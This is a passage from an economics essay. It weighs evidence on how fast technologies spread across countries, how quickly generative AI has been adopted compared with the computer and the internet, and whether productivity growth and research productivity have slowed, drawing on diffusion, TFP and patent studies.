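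Sceptics also choose convenient starting dates. ITIF says that half of American homes had a television within eight years of its commercial launch. Ownership reached that level around 1954, so ITIF must be counting from after the Second World War, although American stations began commercial broadcasting in 1941.

Cost is a second problem with the chart. ITIF points out that most Americans were poor when the telephone went on sale, and poor households are slow to adopt even good products. Most households today have some money to spare for new gadgets. This is a good argument against the idea that technology itself has changed character, but if people buy sooner because they are richer, new products still spread faster.

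The speed of adoption also depends on the network a product needs. Telephone companies had to run a wire to every house, and the last houses were the most expensive to reach. Tablet buyers used internet connections they already had. Radio and television, the two old products that spread fastest, received their signals through the air. The household chart therefore compares products that needed a new network with products that could use an existing one.

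Finally, a chart of familiar products leaves out the failures. ITIF lists home robots (on sale since 2002), wearable fitness trackers (2007), consumer 3D printers (2010) and virtual-reality headsets (2015), none of which had reached anywhere near half of homes. These examples show that not everything now spreads as fast as the smartphone, but ITIF doesn't compare them with the failures of the 1920s. It also counts biometrics among the technologies that forecasters promoted in 2000 but that were not widely used twenty years later, though by then millions of people were unlocking their phones with a fingerprint.

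ITIF prefers to compare how fast people built things. Americans had 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900 and 22 million in 1926, growth of about 36% a year. Electricity generation rose from 2 billion kilowatt-hours in 1902 to 69 billion in 1926, or about 16% a year. These figures are good evidence that fast change is not new. But growth from a tiny base looks fast, so these rates depend on the starting date as much as the household chart does.

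### Estimating when a technology arrived

A stronger test would apply one method to many technologies and countries. The best-known attempt, Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), covers 15 technologies in transport, communications, computing, health care, steel and electricity, in 166 countries over two centuries.

They wanted to know the adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. Few countries recorded the first use of anything, so Comin and Hobijn estimated the lag from the shape of later growth. A simplified version of the curve is

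y = b₁ + b₂·t + b₃·ln(t - τ - D)

Here y is the logarithm of how much of the technology a country uses in year t, measured, for example, in telephones or tonnes of steel. The year of invention is τ and the adoption lag is D, so t - τ - D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The full equation also accounts for national income, because rich countries use more of nearly everything.

The growth rate of use on this curve is b₂ + b₃/(t - τ - D), which starts high and falls towards b₂. If b₃ is 1, then ten years after the technology arrives, use grows 10 percentage points a year faster than its long-run rate. The gap is 5 points after twenty years and 2.5 points after forty. A country where growth is still slowing sharply must therefore have adopted the technology recently. The date of arrival can be worked out from the bend in the curve, even if the country's records begin much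 later. The constant b₁, which reflects how intensively the country uses the technology, moves the whole curve up or down without changing the bend.

This curve has no ceiling, unlike an S-curve. An S-curve suits the share of people who have adopted a technology, which can't exceed 100%, but a household can keep adding electrical appliances for decades. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow S-curves once the measure includes how much each adopter uses them.

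Comin and Hobijn put the average adoption lag at 45 years. Their earlier estimate, in a 2008 draft, was 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation and differences between countries for 18%. Newer technologies had shorter lags throughout the two centuries, so the trend began long before computers or post-war globalisation. Japan also shortened its own lags between the late nineteenth century and the middle of the twentieth, as did the fast-growing East Asian economies after 1950.

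In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a paper for WIPO, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo applied much the same method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, with data up to 2023 for some of the technologies. The table shows some of their results, with intensity of use converted to percentages.

| Technology | Dated from | Average adoption lag (years) | Average intensity of use (advanced economies = 100%) |
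|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 62% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 | 72% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 43% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

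On the fitted trend, the adoption lag falls by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology was invented, so it halves about every 62 years. The lag fell most in developing economies, where the trend estimates are about 94 years for a technology invented in 1820 and 19 years for one invented in 1950. In advanced economies, the estimates fell from about 39 years to 16 over the same period.

### How far to trust the shrinking lags

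Some of this decline comes from the method. In data that end in 2023, a technology invented in 2009 can't show a lag longer than 14 years, while the lag for the ships of 1788 could exceed two centuries. Countries that have not yet adopted a technology are also left out of its average. But this bias can't explain the whole trend. Even the slowest countries in the sample had adopted the personal computer by the early 1990s, about 19 years after its invention, and the records continue well after that.

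Measured lags also depend on the invention date chosen. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype, which gives a lag of 37 years. Americans were driving electric cars around 1900, and an earlier date would make the lag well over a century. The estimates for single countries are rough. The researchers kept estimates that put a technology's arrival up to ten years before its invention, and even with this allowance only 57% of their country-technology pairs passed their tests of plausibility and precision.

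They also report that lags have shortened about six times faster for technologies invented after 1990 than for earlier ones. But this result rests on three technologies, the second, third and fourth generations of mobile networks. Each generation replaced equipment in a network that phone companies already ran, and solar power took longer to arrive than the telephone did, so the result is weak evidence about technologies in general.

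The two-century decline in lags is much better supported than the recent jump. It began before the data could have cut off the longest lags, it appears in three overlapping samples, and it fits what we know about shipping, trade and communications.

### Arrival and intensive use

A country can get a technology early and still make little use of it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) measured when 25 technologies arrived in 139 countries and how intensively each was used. The lag between invention and arrival averaged 42 years, and it fell faster in poor countries than in rich ones. But the gap in use grew. On average, non-Western countries used technologies about half as intensively as Western ones, and they were further behind on recent inventions than on those of two centuries ago.

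This difference matters for incomes. Comin and Mestieri calculated that changes in how technologies spread would alone have multiplied the income gap between Western and other countries by 2.9 from 1820 to 2000, compared with the actual increase by a factor of 3.9. Poor countries fell behind in the nineteenth century largely because technologies reached them late, and in the twentieth because they used those technologies much less than Western countries did.

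This can be true even though Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that, within a typical technology, countries' levels of use converge by about 4% a year, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925. A country that adopts late starts far behind and then partly catches up, so the gap narrows as the technology ages. But the country may still settle at half the leaders' level, and it may settle lower for later technologies.

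Fink and colleagues report that the gap in use has begun to close for technologies invented after 1990. Their evidence again comes from the three generations of mobile networks, but their data for these count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they use it. For mobile phones and the internet, the average country in their sample is still at less than half the level of advanced economies.

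None of this work can show whether rich countries now reach intensive use sooner than they once did. Fink and colleagues measured each technology against the advanced economies' own average, so the flat trend they found for those economies was inevitable. It is not evidence, as they took it to be, that these countries make full use of every technology, old or new.

### Generative AI against the computer and the internet

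Generative AI is the newest test, and one of the few with comparable records for an older technology. In 1984 the US government began asking Americans whether they used a computer for their job. Forty years later, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, asked a national sample of adults aged 18 to 64 almost the same question about generative AI.

In 1984, three years after the launch of the IBM PC, 25% of workers used a computer at work. In late 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT, 27% used generative AI at work. Outside work, the figures were 34% for AI and 5% for the computer. Bick and colleagues suggest that cost is one reason. A computer was expensive in 1984, while many AI products are free and run on devices people already own. In 2022, about 97% of working-age Americans lived in a home with internet access.

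The start dates are debatable here too, and Bick and colleagues disclose that they chose them partly on ChatGPT's advice. Counting from 1977, when three popular home computers went on sale, would make 1984 the seventh year and computer adoption even slower. The 1984 question also covered computers of any kind, including terminals connected to an office mainframe. But generative AI could be given an earlier start date, because OpenAI began offering outside developers access to GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2020.

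*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that the share of adults who use generative AI for any purpose rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. (Their first estimate for late 2024 was 39.6%, which they later revised upwards.) Generative AI therefore took about three and a half years from ChatGPT's launch to pass 60%, half as long as the internet took from 1995. If we count from GPT-3, it took about six years, nearly as long as the internet.

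AI adoption has grown almost exactly linearly since 2024, at about 10 percentage points a year. That is only a little faster than the internet, which grew by about 8 points a year as it went from 20% to 60% adoption. Most of AI's lead comes from its first two years, when people who already had a phone and an internet connection could try it in minutes.

### How much people use AI

Other surveys give very different adoption rates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and about 78% of the workforce was employed by a firm that used AI. These figures are compatible because large firms are the most likely to use AI, and firms with 250 or more employees make up fewer than 1% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. A large firm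 can also count as an adopter when only one employee uses AI.

The wording of survey questions affects measured adoption just as much. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". When it asked about any business function instead, the rate in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points, more than doubling. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* that the United States is ahead of Europe in worker surveys but behind it in firm surveys. A chart that combines adoption figures from differently worded surveys is therefore nearly useless, so the repeated 1984 question is especially valuable.

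The surveys agree more closely that most people use AI little at work. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Among those whose employers had introduced AI, only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation works. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, reports that adoption is growing rapidly, but that most firms use AI little or not at all and its effects on productivity have been small so far.

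Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which of the main tasks in their occupation they did with AI's help. More than 20% of workers used AI for their jobs in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% did in only one out of six. No task had more than 70% of workers using AI for it. People who do nearly the same work differ widely in whether they use AI at all, so technical limits can't be the only thing holding back its use. Experienced users apply it to more tasks, which suggests that people make a one-time effort to learn the tool and then extend it to other work. If so, workers should use AI for more tasks over time.

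The average time each user spends on generative AI at work is growing slowly. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of employed adults who used generative AI for work in the previous week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of all work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. These figures imply that hours of use per weekly user grew by only about 11% in nearly two years, and that more than three quarters of the growth in hours came from new users. However, the surveys count people's time, so they miss most of the work that AI agents do unattended, which could grow quickly without increasing hours of use.

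Countries also differ more in how much workers use AI than in how many use it, as Comin and Mestieri found for earlier technologies. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used AI for their jobs, compared with between 26% and 36% in six European countries, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026). But Americans spent 5.2% of their work hours using it, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy.

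New technologies clearly arrive in countries decades sooner than they used to, and arrival has sped up most in poor countries. People also start using them sooner, mainly when they are cheap products that run on networks and devices people already have. There is no good evidence that intensive use comes sooner than it did. In 1984 the government asked workers whether they used a computer but not for how many hours, so nobody can tell whether intensive use of AI at work is growing faster or more slowly than intensive use of computers did.

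## Has productivity growth sped up or slowed down?

If a new technology helps enough people, the economy should get more output from the same resources. Productivity statistics therefore combine the effects of all technologies, fast and slow, without anyone having to decide which inventions to count. Economists rely on two measures, labour productivity, which is output per hour of work, and total factor productivity (TFP), which compares output with all the labour and capital used to produce it. They usually treat TFP growth as technological progress.

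### How economists calculate it

Statisticians can't observe TFP directly, so they estimate how much extra labour and capital should have raised output and call the rest of the growth TFP growth. *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives the figures for private American businesses outside farming. In 2025 their output grew 2.6%. Capital, which includes software as well as machines and buildings, grew 2.7%. Labour grew 1.1% because of longer hours and a more skilled workforce.

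BLS weights each input by its share of costs. The published figures imply weights of about three eighths for capital and five eighths for labour, so the two inputs together grew by

(3/8 × 2.7%) + (5/8 × 1.1%) = 1.7%

Subtracting this from output growth leaves 0.9%. BLS, which works with unrounded numbers, gives 0.8%.

Labour productivity, which also rises when workers have more equipment, grew 2.2% in the same year. Extra capital per hour worked contributed about 0.9 percentage points and a better-skilled workforce about 0.4.

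TFP is an imperfect measure of technology because it includes all growth in output that statisticians can't attribute to labour or capital. According to BLS, this includes the effects of economies of scale and the movement of resources between businesses. Recessions and recoveries also affect TFP. According to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, it rose 3.9% in 2021 and fell 1.1% in 2022, but the fall does not mean that technology got worse.

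TFP also leaves out much of technology's contribution. Capital grew 2.7% in 2024, and software, research and other intellectual property accounted for 1.6 percentage points of that. When a company spends more on these, the normal return on that spending counts as capital's contribution, and only gains beyond it count as TFP. A surge in investment in new technology can therefore raise labour productivity well before it raises TFP, and it may never raise TFP.

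### Gordon's one great wave

Robert Gordon's 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* is the best-known case that progress has slowed. The table shows his estimates of TFP growth beside more recent ones from BLS. Gordon and BLS use different methods, so small differences between their estimates mean little.

| Period | TFP growth per year | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.9% | Gordon |
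| 1970–1994 | 0.6% | Gordon |
| 1994–2004 | 1.0% | Gordon |
| 2004–2014 | 0.4% | Gordon |
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | BLS |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3% | BLS |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% | BLS |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0% | BLS |

Gordon attributes the surge to a cluster of inventions from the late nineteenth century, including electric power, the internal combustion engine, the telephone and modern plumbing. They took decades to spread and led to others, such as air conditioning and motorways. By about 1970 most of these one-off gains were complete. A family that stops carrying water from a well saves hours every week, but no later invention can save those hours again. Computers then produced a smaller and shorter surge. In Gordon's view, this was because they transformed communication, entertainment and office work but changed much less about food, housing or transport.

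Gordon's account of why growth slowed after 1970 is convincing, but it is much weaker as a forecast, because nobody can show that inventors have run out of comparable ideas. He predicted that output per hour would grow about 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts growth at 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. So far the forecast looks too low, although it has fourteen years left to run and the BLS figure leaves out government, where measured productivity tends to grow more slowly.

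### Equal percentages or equal amounts

Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, thinks there was no slowdown to explain. In *Additive Growth*, a 2022 working paper, he argued that TFP rises by about the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls over time. According to NYU Stern's *How Should We Assess Economic Growth?*, he reasons that new ideas add to the stock of knowledge but do not multiply it.

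Suppose American total factor productivity (TFP) was 1 in 1947 and has since risen by 0.025 a year. Its annual growth rate starts at 2.5%, then falls to 1.25% after forty years, when TFP reaches 2, and to 1% after sixty, when it reaches 2.5. Actual TFP growth fell by about that much.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested this idea by comparing two models, one in which TFP rises by a trend amount each year and one in which it rises by a trend percentage. Both models allow for random noise and a drifting trend. For each year from the 1890s on, they used the data available in that year to forecast the range of likely TFP levels ten years later. They scored each model by the probability it had assigned to the actual outcome.

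They began with 90% confidence in the exponential model and updated it as the scores came in. They weakened the effect of each score because a lucky run of forecasts can look decisive. Even so, by the 1980s their confidence in the linear model was close to 100%. When they used only the figures for 1909 to 1949, which Robert Solow had when he established the standard method in 1957, the two models did about equally well.

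The linear model also outperformed the exponential model in most of 23 countries with data since 1950. The exponential model's forecast errors over ten years were 30% to 60% larger. TFP followed a nearly straight line even in Taiwan and South Korea during their "miracle" decades. The result for China was unclear because its TFP had stagnated before rising rapidly from about 1980.

If the linear result holds, technology as economists measure it does not grow exponentially, let alone hyperbolically. Living standards would still rise by more each year, because firms invest in more capital as TFP rises, but their growth rate would fall towards zero. If capital earns a third of income, standard growth theory makes output per hour proportional to TFP to the power of 1.5. As TFP goes from 1 to 2 to 3, output per hour rises from 1 to 2.8 to 5.2.

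Defenders of exponential growth can fairly reply that the yearly increase in TFP has not stayed constant. By Philippon's own account, it rose in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. On a scale where American TFP was 1 in 1890, Jones and colleagues estimate a yearly increase of about 0.02 before the 1930s and 0.07 by 1950. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can follow an exponential over centuries, just as a series of S-curves can. The linear model describes the stretches between jumps but can't predict the next jump. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that they can reject only a strong upward bend, so a curve between linear and exponential could fit as well.

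A speech by the president of the St. Louis Fed, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (Musalem, 2026), gives a possible explanation for why overall productivity could grow by constant amounts while individual technologies improve by steady percentages. When one industry becomes more productive, its prices fall, and workers and money often move to industries where productivity grows more slowly, which holds back the average. The constant gains Philippon finds are also less reassuring because producing them takes far more researchers than it used to.

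### What the statistics miss

Some people argue that the slowdown is a measurement error. Search engines, maps and video calls are often free, so they add little to measured output however useful they are. When a new product replaces an old one, statisticians also have to decide how much of the price difference is inflation and how much is improvement. If the old product has disappeared, they often assume that its price would have changed at the same rate as the prices of products still on sale. This understates progress if the replacement is a bigger improvement than usual.

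Philippe Aghion and four colleagues estimated in 2019 that this practice hid about half a percentage point of American growth a year between 1983 and 2013, which is a lot when measured TFP growth is around 1%. But the missing growth would have had to increase to explain why growth slowed after 2005, and they found that it hardly did.

Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, reached a similar conclusion in 2017. He calculated that the slowdown after 2004 had cost the United States about $3 trillion of output a year. Published estimates of the value of the internet and related technologies to their users, including free services, fell far short of that. Productivity had also slowed in dozens of countries, and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much each country used or produced information technology. Gordon adds that the old statistics left out even more, including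 most of the value of clean water and antibiotics.

Missing growth does matter for Philippon's result, though. If we add half a percentage point a year to the linear example above, growth still falls, from 3% to 1.5% after sixty years. But the amount added each year rises by about two thirds, because the lower rate applies to a higher level. With that correction, TFP growth would be slower than exponential but faster than linear.

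### The pickup since 2022

Labour productivity growth has recovered since the weak 2010s. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) puts growth in business output per hour at 3.3% a year from 1996 to 2004, 1.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 2.5% from the start of 2023 to mid-2026. BLS first estimated growth for the year to the third quarter of 2026 at 2.1% (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then raised it to 2.4% in December. The same revision raised that quarter's annualised growth rate from 3.6% to 4.9%, so a single quarter's figure is weak evidence. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since 1947, so the recent pace is a return to normal.

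TFP gives a weaker signal. It can rise without any new technology, as when a restaurant fills more tables with the same cooks and kitchen. The San Francisco Fed publishes a version adjusted for how hard people work and how long machines run. Its *Total Factor Productivity* page shows that ordinary TFP grew 1.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while the adjusted version fell 0.42%. Technology surely did not get worse, so part of that fall must be noise, and economists will revise the figures. But the adjusted series shows no sign of a surge so far. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, quoted growth of only 0.2% for the year to the end of 2025.

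Economists also use statistical models to estimate the probability that the economy has entered a long period of faster growth. Abdelrahman and Foerster's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (San Francisco Fed, 2026) puts it at 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on adjusted TFP, using data to the end of 2025. When they reran the model with data ending in 1997, after the computer boom had begun, the results were just as mixed, and labour productivity again gave the higher probability. A low estimate today is therefore weak evidence against a boom, but the comparison is also weak evidence for one, because they chose a period when a boom did occur.

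Federal Reserve staff think AI did not cause most of the pickup. Carollo and colleagues judge that the recent improvement probably comes from factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Musalem suggests one such factor, heavy investment in many kinds of automation as wages and other costs rose after the pandemic. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Kansas City Fed study, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found that a few industries account for most of the gains. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use AI more, but this explains little of the overall change.

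The evidence on the other side comes from the information sector. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. AI is most useful in software, so any effect should appear there first. The timing of the national pickup also seems to fit, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But 2022 was a poor year for productivity, so growth measured from the start of 2023 looks better than growth measured from 2019.

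Output per hour has grown about one percentage point a year faster since the start of 2023 than it did from 2005 to 2022, which adds up to roughly 3.3% more output per hour by mid-2026. Americans were then using generative AI in 6.3% of their work hours. By this rough estimate, AI would have had to raise output in those hours by about half to explain the whole difference, unless agents working unattended did much of the extra work.

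Gains of that size are possible for some programmers today, but they are well above those in the older studies. Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, cites a study in which an AI assistant raised customer-support staff's productivity by about 14%, and a trial in which experienced programmers became about 19% slower. He blames a "verification tax", the time people spend checking work that looks right but may be wrong. Participants in both studies used much weaker tools than those of late 2026, but checking is still a problem wherever mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

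AI's contribution could also be larger than the statistics show. Firms have to retrain staff, reorganise work and write new software before they benefit from a major technology, and statisticians count the cost of this effort more completely than the lasting assets it creates. Musalem calls the result a "J-curve", in which measured productivity is too low at first and may later be too high. This is a reason to expect better figures later, but people could also use it to explain away disappointing ones for years. Forecasts of what AI will eventually add to yearly TFP growth range from 0.07 to 2.10 percentage points, according to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. Only the upper end would bring TFP growth back above its average from 1920 to 1970.

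## Does each advance take more research than the last?

Productivity statistics measure what an economy gains from new ideas, but not how much work went into finding them. American TFP has grown more slowly since 1970 than in the half-century before, while companies, universities and governments have spent far more on research.

Economists compare the two by dividing the growth rate by the amount of research. They call the result research productivity, so by definition

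growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Suppose 10,000 researchers improve a technology by 2% a year, and a generation later it takes 40,000 to achieve the same 2%. The technology is improving as fast as before, but research productivity has fallen by three quarters.

### The idea equation

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer built a model of growth in which each researcher finds new ideas in proportion to the ideas already known. Doubling the number of researchers then doubles the growth rate. That did not happen, as Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, point out. American output has grown by about 2% a year for two centuries despite large increases in research. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a more flexible equation. With an extra exponent that he and others often include, it is

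dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1-β)

A is the stock of ideas, t is time in years, R is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, which economists call "stepping on toes". If rival teams pursue the same discovery, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of ideas, and λ is below 1.

Past ideas can help researchers by serving as tools, but they can also make new ideas harder to find because earlier researchers took the easy ones. The exponent β describes the net effect. As the stock of ideas grows, each researcher finds more new ideas if β is below 1, fewer if it is above 1, and the same number if it is exactly 1.

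The percentage growth rate is δ·R^λ·A^(-β), which falls as A rises whenever β is above 0. So research productivity can fall even when past ideas help researchers, if 1% more ideas raises each researcher's output by less than 1%. With a constant number of researchers, the model becomes the general growth equation dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), with B = -β. The table starts every case at 2% growth and sets λ to 1.

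| β | Growth with a constant number of researchers | Growth when researchers increase 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | Rises, and becomes infinite after 100 years | Rises, and becomes infinite after 55 years |
| 0 (Romer) | Stays at 2% | Rises to 5.4% after 50 years |
| 1 | Falls to 1% after 50 years | Stays at 2% |
| 3 | Falls to 0.5% after 50 years | Falls to 0.9% after 50 years, then levels off near 0.7% |

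For any β above 0, growth eventually settles at λn/β, where n is the yearly growth rate of the number of researchers.

Estimates of the two exponents vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists studies that put the exponent on effort, λ, between 0.10 and 0.85 and the exponent on past ideas, 1 - β, between 0.02 and 1.44. At the top of the second range, β is negative, so even a constant number of researchers would produce explosive growth. Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, give less extreme results. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes two of them. One found weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas, and the other found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of ideas by only 41%.

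Many of these studies count patents as ideas, so changes in patent law and company strategy affect the results. The size of β also depends on the unit used to measure ideas. If the stock of patents grows three times as fast as TFP, a β of 3 measured in TFP becomes a β of 1 measured in patents. The choice of unit doesn't change the sign of β, which determines whether a constant number of researchers can produce explosive growth.

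### Eighteen times the researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues made the best-known measurements of research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They usually measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, and they call the result the effective number of researchers.

The main example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. Doubling the density of transistors now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept growing at about 35% a year under Moore's law while the number of researchers rose, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year.

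"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares the growth of crop yields with spending on seed research. The effective number of researchers improving maize and soya seeds rose more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009, but yields grew no faster. A broader measure that includes research on pests and weeds rose much less, so the size of the fall in research productivity depends on which research is counted.

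For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts new drugs whose active ingredient American regulators had never approved. Research effort rose about ninefold from 1970 to the mid-2010s, while yearly approvals did not quite double, so research productivity fell to about a fifth of its starting level. The paper also compares years of life saved from cancer and heart disease with the number of scientific papers or clinical trials on each disease. These results were more mixed. Research productivity for cancer rose until the 1980s and then fell.

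For the whole American economy, they divided TFP growth by total investment in intellectual property, again adjusted for wages. That category includes software and films as well as laboratory research. This measure of research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, and research productivity fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Nearly all of this fall comes from the rise in effort, since TFP growth slowed by less than a factor of two.

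The national figure and the studies of single products are stronger evidence together than either is alone. The national figure is weak by itself because, if an economy keeps adding new products and divides its researchers among them, total effort can rise while each product gets the same attention and improves at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues tested this explanation on single products and found that research productivity fell there too. But their cases included old products such as chips and maize, and researchers might be far more productive in fields that barely existed in 1970.

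Research productivity fell somewhat faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, but it fell much less relative to the progress made. Each 1% rise in transistor density cut research productivity by about 0.2%, compared with about 3% for each 1% rise in total factor productivity (TFP). Chip engineers used up the easy ideas quickly because they made such rapid progress.

### Percentages, amounts and wages

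Bloom and colleagues treat constant percentage growth as normal. *Should-Read*, a comment on the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's website, asks why that should be the benchmark. This is a good question, because Philippon's evidence suggests that TFP rises by constant amounts.

Across the economy, research productivity still fell roughly sixteenfold between the 1930s and the 2000s when measured by the absolute amount, rather than the percentage, added to TFP per researcher. The two measures differ because, on Gordon's estimates, TFP multiplied by about 2.5 over that period, so a given percentage increase added 2.5 times as much to TFP at the end.

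For chips, the conclusion reverses if progress is measured by the number of transistors added instead of the percentage increase. After forty years of doubling every two years, a single doubling adds about a million times as many transistors per square millimetre as the first did. There are 18 times as many researchers, so each one adds more than 50,000 times as many transistors as before. The percentage benchmark makes more sense here because customers value the millionth transistor less than the first, but nobody knows exactly how many transistors make one unit of progress.

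Researchers also disagree about how to adjust research spending for rising prices and wages. Suppose a laboratory pays 100 scientists $100,000 each, and decades later pays 100 scientists $200,000 each, while consumer prices stay the same. Adjusting for consumer prices shows that research effort has doubled, while adjusting for wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, shows no change. If pay rose because the whole economy became more productive, the wage adjustment is better, but if it rose because the scientists became more skilled, the price adjustment captures a real increase in effort.

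Fort and colleagues use consumer prices for this second reason and describe the choice as conservative. When wages outpace prices, their method makes measured effort grow faster and so understates any rise in patents per unit of effort. Bloom and colleagues' choice is conservative too, since adjusting by consumer prices would have produced an even steeper fall in research productivity. The choice of adjustment therefore can't explain why the two teams disagree.

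### Are ideas or growth harder to find?

The larger difference is what each team counts as research output. Bloom and colleagues infer the output of ideas from economic growth or better performance, while Fort and colleagues count patents directly and ask separately whether patents still lead to growth. Fort and colleagues linked American patents to confidential Census Bureau records on every private employer outside farming from 1977 to 2021. They found the familiar pattern, in which research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

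In their data, patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose about 50% by the mid-2010s. Patents per dollar fell among companies listed on the stock market, the group that earlier researchers often studied. But listed companies' share of patents shrank from 63% to 55%, so the earlier studies were missing a growing part of American invention.

Fort and colleagues also compared each firm with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% got about 2.5% more patents. By the mid-2010s, the same increase brought about 4.6% more. They also checked whether firms in general were producing fewer patents than their research would predict. They found this in only two of 18 versions of the test, but one of those was the most direct, which compared patents granted with research spending.

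Rising patents per dollar are compatible with Jones's equation. The total stock of American patents roughly doubled over the period, so the percentage increase in that stock from a typical research dollar fell by about a quarter. If λ is 1, these figures imply a β of about 0.4, so past ideas help but growth still fades without more research. If λ is 0.5, β is negative, which implies explosive growth. Patent counts can't settle the matter without a good estimate of duplication among research teams. The legal changes of the 1980s also raised the number of patents, which would make research look more productive than it was.

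Fort and colleagues' second test addresses the worry about patent quality. The link between patents and growth strengthened over time, whereas it should have weakened if firms had simply filed more trivial patents. Around 1980, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at firms whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. From 2012 to 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. These are correlations, and a popular product might raise both a firm's sales and its patenting.

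They blame slower growth on forces that held back sales at all the firms after the early 2000s. They can't identify those forces, but they suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large companies find it easier to keep rivals out. If so, inventors still find ideas, but each idea spreads less widely and does less for the economy.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, report something similar for American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. Firms' returns on research have risen sharply, and they infer that rivals' inventions are making each firm's research obsolete sooner. A firm can then earn a high return by taking customers from a competitor while the economy as a whole gains little. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, suggests that ideas have become harder to sell.

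In all these explanations, the economy now gets less growth from each unit of research. The proposed causes differ, which matters for policy. If the easy ideas are gone, a country needs ever more researchers to keep growing. If ideas spread poorly, better competition rules might restore growth without extra research.

### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

Citations offer a way to study ideas without economic data. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents from about six decades. They wanted to know how often new work replaces the work it builds on. Their measure, the CD index, looks at later papers that cite a given paper or anything in its reference list, usually within five years:

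CD = (F - B) / (F + B + O)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and O is the number that cite only the references. A score of 1 means that no later paper cites the references, as if the paper had made them unnecessary. The score is -1 when every later paper that cites the paper also cites its references.

For example, if 8 later papers cite only the new paper, 2 cite both and 30 cite only its references, the score is (8 − 2)/40, or 0.15. If the new paper had also cited a popular methods paper that 160 other later papers cited, the score would drop to 6/200, or 0.03, although the discovery is the same. Longer reference lists can therefore lower scores, and Park and colleagues made several adjustments for this.

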